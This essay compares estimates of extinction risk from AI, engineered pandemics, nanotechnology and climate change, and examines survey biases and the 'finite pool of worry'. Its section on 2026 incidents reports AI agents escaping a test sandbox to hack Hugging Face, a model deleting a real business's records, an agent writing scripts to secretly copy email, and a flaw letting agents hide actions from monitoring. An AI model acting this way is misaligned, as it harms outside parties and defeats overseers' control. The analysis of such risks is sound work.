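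Because the argument needs all four premises, modest disagreements about each one produce a very large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, puts the risk at 41%. Someone who gives each 30% puts it at 0.8%, about one-fiftieth as high. Vermeer calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they rest on critical assumptions that nobody can test. That is a fair criticism of the percentages, but people who are sure that AI won't cause extinction also rely on untestable assumptions.

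### What the incidents of 2026 show

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their restricted environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision. The OpenAI agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed some private data, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

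Between July and September Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which testers had mistakenly given its models internet access. In one, a model mistook a real business for its fictional target and deleted some of the business's records. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents were "totally preventable". OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he said, and the barriers meant to contain them were badly designed. Mitchell also blamed the people who had failed to make the tests safe. These criticisms have considerable merit, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test.

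Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, described the July incident much as LeCun did but drew the opposite conclusion. The company asked its agents to do well in an exam, he said, so they stole information from another company. OpenAI called their actions unintended. If the agents followed their instructions and still did something nobody wanted, that is the Midas problem on a small scale. LeCun's expectation that good engineering will keep AI safe is also less reassuring than he thinks, because some of the richest laboratories in the world had just failed at it.

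Russell called the incidents "significant loss of control events". A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents in July, but it contained them once it knew what they were doing.

The incidents support the claims that an AI system can pursue a goal in ways its developers did not intend, and that it may gain unauthorized access when this helps. They are much weaker evidence that people could not recover. The agents were trying to do well on a test, nobody died, and people repaired the damage.

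On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a case that is harder to explain by the task the agent was given. The agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but it isn't sure.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. This 8% rise could easily come from people using more agents or paying more attention to them. Greater attention can also lead people to suspect AI wrongly. When computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November, the homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible.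 The failures have since been linked to a lack of network capacity, a software bug and the installation of a router.

### Pauses and ratings

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity risk level in the company's own framework. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Later that month another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again.

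That pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI tightened security and cut off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

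The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took the danger of hacking seriously, since it lost time in a competitive market, but they are weak evidence about extinction. A "Critical" rating for cybersecurity measures what a model could do to computers, and there is no accepted way to convert it into a probability of extinction. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even that would be far less severe than extinction, and the damage would be less than a tenth of the $10 trillion that *Global Catastrophic Risks* gave as its threshold.

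Some of the engineers go much further. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote in September that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger agreed that his colleagues believe this and himself put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the fears are sincere but the percentages are guesswork. Marcus accepts that Coxon can report what people in the laboratories think, but doubts that their expertise extends to how wars work. Marcus's distinction seems right, because the engineers know more than almost anybody about whether developers can control an AI system but have no special knowledge of whether a hostile one could kill eight billion people.

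### A threat that can plan

The most distinctive claim about AI is that it could pursue aims and adapt to whatever people did to stop it. Pathogens adapt too. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and flu viruses change enough that manufacturers have to update the vaccine regularly. But the AI in "AI 2027" plans for a germ to stay harmless until everyone has caught it and then kill them all. Evolution cannot plan ahead like this, because natural selection favours whatever spreads now.

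Fossil fuels do not adapt, though the companies that sell them do. Drexler's replicators would have copied a fixed design, so defenders who found a weakness could have kept exploiting it.

Armies and terrorists can plan, and they could choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't stop. But most human attackers have to fear retaliation or, with a plague that could end humanity, the disease itself. An AI could not catch the disease, though people might still be able to deter it by threatening its power supply, at least while they controlled the power stations.

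This is a real difference between AI and the other threats, but it matters only if AI systems develop harmful aims that people fail to correct. The difference makes the loss-of-control argument more frightening if its premises are true, but it is not evidence that they are true.

### Making other dangers worse, and smaller

AI could also make the other threats more dangerous. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of WIRED interviews, gives examples. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute fears that unreliable models in nuclear operations could cause catastrophic failures, and complains that people often discuss extinction without measurable evidence. Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND, worries that AI tools for planning experiments could reduce the time and expertise needed to make a dangerous pathogen. The trial of AI help for laboratory novices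 has so far found no clear effect.

AI's ability to design weapons may be a bigger concern than its ability to teach people how to make them. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers had an AI system built to find medicines propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. These were only computer predictions, and chemical weapons do not spread from person to person. Applying the same approach to pathogens would be much more worrying.

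AI is not the only threat that makes others worse. Climate change could raise the risk of war, and a nanofactory able to make almost anything could have made almost any weapon. Drexler's supporters described nanotechnology much as people now describe AI, as a general-purpose tool that would transform medicine, industry and war. The main difference is that AI already exists and millions of people use it. All three routes to extinction that RAND examined depend on other dangers, so listing AI separately risks counting the same deaths twice.

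The same abilities can reduce risks. In September, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, that could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising that it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw.

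Whether such discoveries make people safer depends on who makes them first and how quickly everyone else installs the fix. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told WIRED that AI may give attackers a temporary advantage over the next few years, because defences take time to adapt.

The other technologies have benefits of this kind too. The study of pathogens produces vaccines, Freitas's defence against grey dust was itself made of nanotechnology, and cheap energy from fossil fuels helped make countries rich enough to cope with disasters. But people can increasingly get energy from other sources, such as solar panels. The benefits of AI look harder to separate from its dangers. The same agent can find a flaw to repair it or to exploit it, and the only difference may be what somebody asked it to do.

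### A danger that pays

AI also brings in a lot of money. Anthropic's leaked prospectus reportedly warned of "existential risks to humanity" and showed revenue of $4.6 billion last year, with an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July.

Commercial pressure separates AI from engineered pathogens and molecular nanotechnology. A company that stops training AI may lose its customers and investors to a rival, whereas scientists could renounce mirror bacteria fairly easily because nobody was selling them, and Drexler's nanofactories never had customers. Commercial pressure does not separate AI from climate change, because fossil fuels earn far more than AI and whole countries depend on the income.

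Oil companies spent decades casting doubt on climate science, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies have signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Some critics think these warnings are advertising. Marcus argues that every warning of extinction brings the companies more investment. LeCun is just as sceptical of the warnings but calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

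Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the investment in AI. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry. More recently, the warnings have led American politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public, which makes it less likely that the warnings are meant as advertising.

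A company can also believe its own warnings and keep building if it expects a less careful competitor to build the same thing anyway. Bengio, who wants the most advanced AI work to slow down, says the United States and China are struggling for dominance, and so are the companies. Drexler made a similar case for developing molecular manufacturing, but nobody was close to building an assembler at the time.

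## How large each risk is estimated to be

Published estimates of the chance that AI will end humanity differ enormously. Scott Alexander's upper figure is 1 in 3, while the lowest in a comparison by Hadshar, from the researcher James Fodor, is 1 in 200,000 by 2120. For engineered plagues, Ord's 1 in 30 is about 20,000 times the bottom of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range. Nobody can settle these disagreements by counting past cases, because there are none. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins add that people are too unlike other species for animal extinctions to be much of a guide. These estimates are judgments that depend heavily on who is asked and how.

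### Who answered, and what they were asked

The 2008 Oxford conference survey from which Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their pandemic figures also covered other threats. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median estimates of each threat's chance of causing extinction before 2100. The estimates were highest for molecular nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI, at 5% each, followed by all wars combined at 4%, the worst engineered pandemic at 2%, nuclear war at 1% and a nanotechnology accident at 0.5%. Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many people took part, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

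The questionnaire also asked about disasters short of extinction. The median estimate of the chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people was 10%, five times the estimate for extinction. For nuclear war, the billion-death estimate was ten times the extinction estimate. For AI, both estimates were 5%, which suggests that participants expected an AI able to kill a billion people to go on and kill everyone.

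For *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) collected existing estimates instead of running a survey. They looked for threats with a possible "infinite impact", meaning that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They excluded threats whose effects were too limited (such as tsunamis), threats that other items already covered (such as population growth), and threats that nobody could prevent or soften (such as a nearby gamma-ray burst). Two workshops, one with risk researchers in Oxford and one with people from finance in London, led them to add the collapse of the global system but remove nothing.

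The rule about prevention makes sense for a report meant to inspire action, but it could exclude a very likely threat. Pamlin and Armstrong called their probabilities placeholders, to be improved later. They gave nanotechnology, synthetic biology and extreme climate change each a 0.01% chance of causing an infinite impact, and for AI they gave only a range, 0–10%. They also estimated the chance of reaching a threshold beyond which a chain of further disasters might lead to an infinite impact. For climate change that chance was 5%, 500 times their estimate for the infinite impact itself.

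In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gives his personal estimates of the chance that each risk will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He puts unaligned AI (AI whose goals do not match people's) at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and climate change at 1 in 1,000. He does not estimate nanotechnology separately but includes it in "other" man-made risks, which he puts at 1 in 50. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", and adds that readers may still rely on them too heavily.

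In February 2024 Ord said that none of his estimates had changed much, and he did not give new ones. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while developments in pandemics and AI were mixed. He was somewhat reassured about AI because language models had been trained on a vast amount of text about human values and were not inherently agents, but he was concerned that the largest companies on Earth were now racing each other. Companies have since turned language models into agents, which weakens one of his reasons for reassurance.

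From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast the risk of human extinction. Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

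The organisers kept extinction by pathogens out of the main tournament because they feared that discussing it would give people dangerous ideas. They asked about it in a separate survey, given before and after the tournament. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that 14 biorisk experts answered the first time and only seven the second.

In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues received survey answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they invited. The median estimate of the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, was 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

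| Estimate | Who answered | Event and period | AI | Nanotechnology | Engineered pandemic | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants, number not stated | Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) | 2% | not asked |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Nobody; collected from earlier work | End of human life, or collapse without recovery, within 100 years (200 for climate) | 0–10% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
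| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | no separate figure | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 29 on AI, 7 on biology | Fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 3% | not asked | 1% | not asked |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 88 on AI, about 75 on biology | Fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% | not asked | 0.01% | not asked |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Some of 2,778 authors | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | not asked | not asked | not asked |

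Comparing figures down a column of this table can be misleading, because those from Ord and the AI researchers include a permanent AI takeover that leaves people alive, while those from Oxford and the tournament do not. Comparing threats within a row is safer because the figures usually refer to the same event, though the tournament's experts on AI and on biology were different people. The estimated risk from AI is higher than that from engineered pandemics in every row that gives a single figure for both. The ratio is three to one for both Ord and the tournament's experts, and 38 to one for the superforecasters.

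The climate change column has the fewest estimates. Nobody asked the Oxford participants about it, although several wrote in "climate-induced disasters" when invited to add other risks. The only two figures in the column are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Halstead's estimate for the indirect routes is lower still, at 1 in 100,000.

### How nanotechnology lost first place

The estimate for nanotechnology fell from 5% in 2008 to 0.01% in 2015, a factor of 500, even though the 2015 estimate covered a broader event than extinction and should have been higher. There is no sign that the people who feared nanotechnology in 2008 were asked again and had changed their minds. The 2015 figure came from a different pair of researchers, Pamlin and Armstrong, who collected different estimates. There are no figures after 2015 because later organisers did not ask about nanotechnology.

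The 2008 figure was probably too high, because it came from conference participants who were already inclined to worry, at a time when a small community of researchers still expected molecular manufacturing within a few decades. The 2015 figure has little more basis, since Pamlin and Armstrong called it a placeholder. The two figures show that opinion changed, but they provide very little evidence about the size of the risk.

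AI moved from joint first to first mainly because the risk it had tied with was no longer on the list. The Oxford median for AI was 5% in 2008. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and the 2022 and 2023 medians for extinction or disempowerment were also 5%. Ord's 10% is higher, but it is one person's estimate and covers more outcomes than the Oxford question did.

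The median estimate was 5% in both 2008 and 2023, but the respondents were different. In 2008 they were attendees at a conference about catastrophe, and in 2023 they were thousands of people who build AI. This is better evidence that the worry is widespread among specialists than that 5% is correct.

### Experts against superforecasters

The tournament was meant to narrow disagreements like these, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, even with money offered for good arguments.

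Experts and superforecasters differed widely on all three man-made threats. AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 3%, eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For nuclear war, the experts' estimate was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%, a factor of about seven. The estimates for engineered pathogens differed by a factor of 100, but there were only seven experts, so a couple of different answers could have changed that factor a great deal.

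Part of the disagreement about AI could be about timing, since someone who thinks powerful AI is a century away will see little danger before 2100. To test this, the organisers later asked people to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AI able to replace human labour cheaply in all kinds of work) had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times, so most of the gap must come from something other than timing.

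Some of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters came from doubts that an AI could or would kill everyone. In the team discussions that Hadshar summarises, sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI might have many possible methods and need to succeed only once. These doubts can't fully explain the disagreement, because the groups also differed on whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, which wouldn't require reaching people in remote places. Experts put the probability of that at 12% and superforecasters at 2.13%.

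People's general temperament may affect their estimates as much as any argument does. Those who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear war, although the evidence about pathogens has little to do with the evidence about AI. Some of this correlation is reasonable, because a person who thinks governments are incompetent should worry more about all of these risks. The correlation would also appear if some people tend to give higher numbers whatever the risk.

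The experts were an unusual group. About 42% had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement. Half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. He met only some of them, but he was among the more worried superforecasters, so he had no obvious motive to disparage them.

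Superforecasters earned their name on questions about politics and economics that resolve within a year or two. They had better reciprocal scores than the experts, and the best scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. A fairly small circle of people who often discuss forecasts with each other would be expected to predict one another well, whether or not they are right about AI.

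Some of the questions have now resolved. In forecasts that closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by more. This counts against the view that the superforecasters' lower risk figures reflect better judgment about AI, but it doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right. When the organisers reviewed the resolved questions, they found no clear difference in long-run risk estimates between people who had forecast well and people who had forecast badly.

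Williams reports that the experts' median forecast for biological weapons attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, yet the same group gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of ending humanity by 2100. The two answers are consistent if the danger comes mainly after 2050, or from laboratory accidents, or from an AI that releases the pathogen itself. Williams also suggests a simpler explanation, that the experts did not connect their overall estimate of the risk with their estimates of the events that would lead to extinction.

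### What a list does to a number

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often different problems cause a car to fail to start. One group saw a diagram with six named causes, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, plus "all other problems". They assigned about 8% of failures to that last category. A second group saw the same diagram with three of the named causes removed. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47% to include the missing causes, but it rose only to 14%. People mostly overlooked the causes the diagram left out, and experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

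Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory on results like this in 1994. They asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students estimated the probabilities of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%. This is the unpacking effect, the tendency to judge an event more probable when its possible causes are listed separately. A named cause is easier to imagine, and people don't have to remember it unaided.

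Partition dependence is a related habit. People asked to spread probability over a set of options tend to start with equal shares and adjust too little, so their answers depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in 2003 by wording a question about the same weather event in two ways. Answers leaned towards one-half when the wording led people to think of two possibilities, that next Sunday would or would not be the hottest day of the week. Answers leaned towards one-seventh when the wording led people to think of seven days, any of which might be the hottest.

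Sandberg and Bostrom named unpacking bias as a likely problem with their own survey, and it is easy to see why. The questionnaire listed eight causes of death, two involving nanotechnology, three involving war or nuclear weapons, two involving disease and one involving AI. The medians for extinction add up to 17.6%:

5 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 17.58%.

The median for the overall risk was 19%, more than the sum of the medians for the separate risks. An unpacking effect should produce the reverse, with the parts adding up to more than the whole. But the categories overlap, which makes the sum hard to interpret. Nuclear wars are also wars, so the 1% for nuclear war belongs inside the 4% for all wars, and an engineered pandemic could be an act of war as well. Medians also need not add up the way individual answers do. The question about the total probably came after the list, since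 the total is last in the results. If so, people had just considered eight specific risks when they answered it. Testing the list's effect would require a second group that saw only the question about the total. Nobody ran that version, so it is unknown how much the list inflated the 19%.

One pair of answers does look like an effect of unpacking, with a specific, vivid description getting a higher estimate than a broad, familiar one. Participants gave nanotechnological weapons a 5% chance of ending humanity and all wars together 4%. Weapons can kill outside a war, if terrorists or an AI use them, but it is strange to rate one kind of weapon that doesn't exist as more dangerous than all the century's wars, fought with every kind of weapon.

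The number of rows given to each threat also affects its total. Nanotechnology had two rows, which add up to 5.5%. AI had one, although a questionnaire could easily have split it into misuse by people and loss of control. Climate change had none. Partition dependence is weaker in a survey like this than in the weather question, because participants could give each disaster any figure they liked and the answers did not have to add up to 100%. Still, a ranking based on adding up each threat's rows will partly reflect how the questionnaire divided the threats.

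The 2023 survey of AI researchers contains a clearer example. The 5% median was for the question about advances in AI causing extinction or disempowerment. Grace and her colleagues asked other respondents how likely "human inability to control" advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second estimate should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Naming a mechanism seems to have doubled the median, even among people who work with probabilities professionally.

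The effect is hard to find in the tournament. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to about 0.5%, but they separately estimated the total at 1%, apparently to leave room for causes nobody had listed. Either careful forecasters resist the effect, or the remaining 0.5% is a rounded guess at those other causes, and it is difficult to say which with numbers this small.

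Splitting up a risk can also make it look smaller. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six steps, each conditional on the ones before. His first four probabilities were 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to about 14% for AI systems that seek power in harmful ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Two further steps, at 40% and 95%, lowered his estimate to 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to over 10%. People who are unsure about a step tend to give it a probability near 50%, and six steps at 50% give 1.6% whatever the subject. Estimates therefore tend to rise with the number of causes a researcher lists and fall with the number of necessary steps, even when the researcher has learned nothing new about the risk.

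### Percentages and odds

How a question is asked can change an estimate by far more than a factor of two. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for the chance of human extinction. People who answered in "1 in X" odds, and who also saw examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times smaller.

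Hardly anybody can hold both opinions, so the most likely explanation is that most of the public has no settled number for extinction and makes one up on the spot using cues in the question. A percentage scale prompts people to think in whole numbers between 1 and 99, while "1 in" odds are familiar from rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes. Someone who wants to say "possible, but very unlikely" may write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other and mean much the same by both.

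Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which feature was responsible. One blamed the use of odds. Another thought the examples mattered more and proposed a cheap, useful experiment to separate the two, in which some people would be given rare events in percentages and others common events in odds.

Running it on experts would be even more useful. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, said the size of the effect had surprised the researchers. He expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, because many of the experts already had firm opinions and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If changing the format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only a hundred, their 3% for AI would become about 1 in 3,000, below Ord's figure for climate change.

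Every estimate in the table was either given as a percentage or converted to one, and that format may have raised them all. If so, it would distort the ranking of the threats less than their absolute size. This is a reason to trust a claim such as "AI worries experts more than engineered pandemics do" further than one such as "AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone".

### Do murky risks look larger?

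*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Ord's estimates rise as the threats get harder to study. Among man-made risks, Ord ranks unaligned AI highest, though people have mainly abstract arguments and loose analogies to go on, and puts climate change near the bottom, where scientists have tested models and a long geological record. The essay argues that we should expect this pattern even if everybody reasons well.

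Suppose two threats each have a 10% chance of being deadly and a 90% chance of being harmless. Researchers investigate the first. Nine times in ten they find that it is harmless, and its estimated risk falls to almost zero. Nobody can work out how to investigate the second, so its estimate stays at 10%. The first threat's estimate is still 10% on average, because 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100% = 10%. But there is a 90% chance that the unstudied threat will be ranked higher.

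It is reasonable to worry more about the second threat, since it might still be deadly and the first is not. People who one day understand the second threat will probably conclude, correctly, that the earlier generation was too worried. The essay gives overpopulation as an example. In the 1960s and 1970s, someone who heard serious scientists predict disaster might sensibly have given them a 10% chance of being right, though in hindsight the danger was not what they feared.

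The estimates depend heavily on the 10% starting point, which one commenter argued was too high because nearly all the ideas that briefly sound like threats to humanity turn out not to be. If 99 in 100 such ideas end up at 1% and the last is certain to destroy humanity, the right starting point is about 2%. The essayist replied that the 10% applied only to the few most plausible candidates, such as nuclear war, AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation, and that honeybee collapse would start below 1%. Another commenter thought that even 50% might not be unreasonable for a technology more powerful than humanity itself. The less evidence there is about a threat, the more its estimate depends on the starting point, which explains much of the spread in the figures for AI.

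The argument fits the history of several threats. The estimated risk from asteroids fell as astronomers tracked them, and the worst climate outcomes came to look less likely as scientists narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. But it doesn't fit nanotechnology. Drexler and Smalley never settled whether self-copying machines were possible, and the question is about as uncertain now as in 2008, yet the estimated risk fell by a factor of 500 and then people stopped estimating it. A threat apparently keeps a high estimate only if it is poorly understood and people still find it urgent enough to estimate.

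AI risk is becoming easier to study because there are now records of AI agents misbehaving. If the essay is right, better evidence will probably lower the risk estimates, though there is a smaller chance that it will raise them a great deal. The likely fall is a poor reason to discount the risk today, because the 10% estimate already allows for the fact that such fears usually fade.

### An assumption that became an estimate

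Some of the figures in circulation are assumptions rather than estimates. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British Treasury, the economist Nicholas Stern had to decide how much weight to give to harm in the distant future. He argued that it is wrong to count people for less just because they will be born later, and that the only good reason to discount their welfare is that they might never exist. He therefore assumed a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would end, and used that as his discount rate for future welfare.

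Over a century, the chance of survival on this assumption is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905,

which leaves a 9.5% chance of extinction. Stern's review itself remarked that this seemed high, and that if it had always been true, it would be remarkable that the human race had lasted so long. The figure had a job to do, which was to keep the discount rate low but above zero. Stern had not studied asteroids, germs or machines to get it.

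Ten years later the Global Challenges Foundation, which had published Pamlin and Armstrong's list, used the figure in its annual report on catastrophic risks. *The Atlantic* repeated it in April 2016 and reported that a typical American was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. The magazine then corrected the article, explaining that it had presented a modelling assumption as a vetted scientific estimate. By then the comparison had spread widely.

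The 9.5% figure reflects a choice about discounting, Ord's 1 in 6 for all existential risks is one philosopher's judgment, and the 19% from Oxford is the median of an informal questionnaire. The three figures roughly agree, but they don't come from three independent studies.

The same circularity affects figures that were meant as estimates. The tournament's background notes on AI gave participants seven earlier figures, four of which were 5%. Another was "0 to 10%", the range that Pamlin and Armstrong gave in 2015. Some of the sources also share contributors. Sandberg, who ran the Oxford survey, contributed to the 2015 report, as did Ord, Drexler and Snyder-Beattie, and Bostrom helped set up the report. None of this is improper in a small field, but when a later group of experts also arrives at something near 5%, their answer may reflect the earlier estimates as much as their own knowledge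 of AI.

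## Whether worry about one threat displaces worry about another

Most people will never read the estimates of these risks, and their worries probably depend more on the news. For about twenty years, psychologists have tested whether a new worry pushes out older ones, mostly with climate change as the older worry, and they have found less support for the idea than its popularity suggests.

### Farmers and a forecast

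The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) set out the "finite pool of worry" in an article on why global warming did not frighten people. More worry about one risk seemed to mean less concern about others, she wrote, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". She saw this as a drawback of campaigners describing the dangers more vividly, and advised scientists and policymakers to consider together all the risks they wanted the public to keep in mind.

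Weber credited the finding to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, but their 1991 paper was about coping with bad events that have happened, rather than worrying about ones that might. They asked people whether they would rather have two events happen on the same day or on different days, and found that people preferred to keep two serious losses apart. They proposed that people cope with a loss by drawing on a limited stock of mental and social resources, which refills with time. If the stock refills, a new threat should push out an old one only for a while.

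In *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) gave farmers in Argentina two versions of the same planting decision, one of which included a forecast of an unfavourable La Niña season. Each time, the farmers rated their worry about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies and the price of crops from 0 to 10. With the forecast, worry about climate rose and worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed.

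This is weak evidence that worry about one threat generally displaces worry about another. Weber doesn't report that worry about supplies or crop prices fell, and it isn't clear why only political worry would. She also doesn't describe a comparison group that did the exercise twice without a forecast, which would show whether political worry falls anyway when farmers are asked about it again. Within each version, farmers who worried more about politics worried less about climate, with correlations of about −0.5, but that may have more to do with their farms than with their capacity for worry. For example, a farmer with good irrigation has less to fear from drought and may be more concerned about taxes.

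A finite pool of attention is a much safer hypothesis than a finite pool of worry, because waking hours are limited and time spent reading about one threat is time not spent on another. Worry has no comparable unit, and someone can lie awake over a mortgage and a biopsy on the same night without the biopsy making them worry less about the mortgage.

People may also set a threat aside on purpose. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this "rational prioritization", meaning that people compare several dangers and temporarily give one a lower priority. Somebody who does this may be as worried as before and has not run out of the capacity to worry.

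### The recession and the pandemic

The 2008 financial crisis looked like a natural test of whether economic worry displaces worry about the climate. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from a high of 47% before the crash to 35% in October 2009. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews the studies that followed. Lorraine Whitmarsh in Britain, and Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal in the United States, found some evidence that the recession had lowered concern about the climate.

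However, *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier research in which the lost concern appeared as doubt about whether climate change was real or severe. People who fear for their jobs have a reason to disbelieve in a problem that looks expensive to solve, whereas someone who has merely run out of worry has no reason to change their mind about the physics. Congress was also fighting over a bill to cap emissions in 2009, which probably turned some Republicans against the whole subject. Hard times may well lower concern about the climate, but the recession is not enough to establish that a shortage of worry is the cause.

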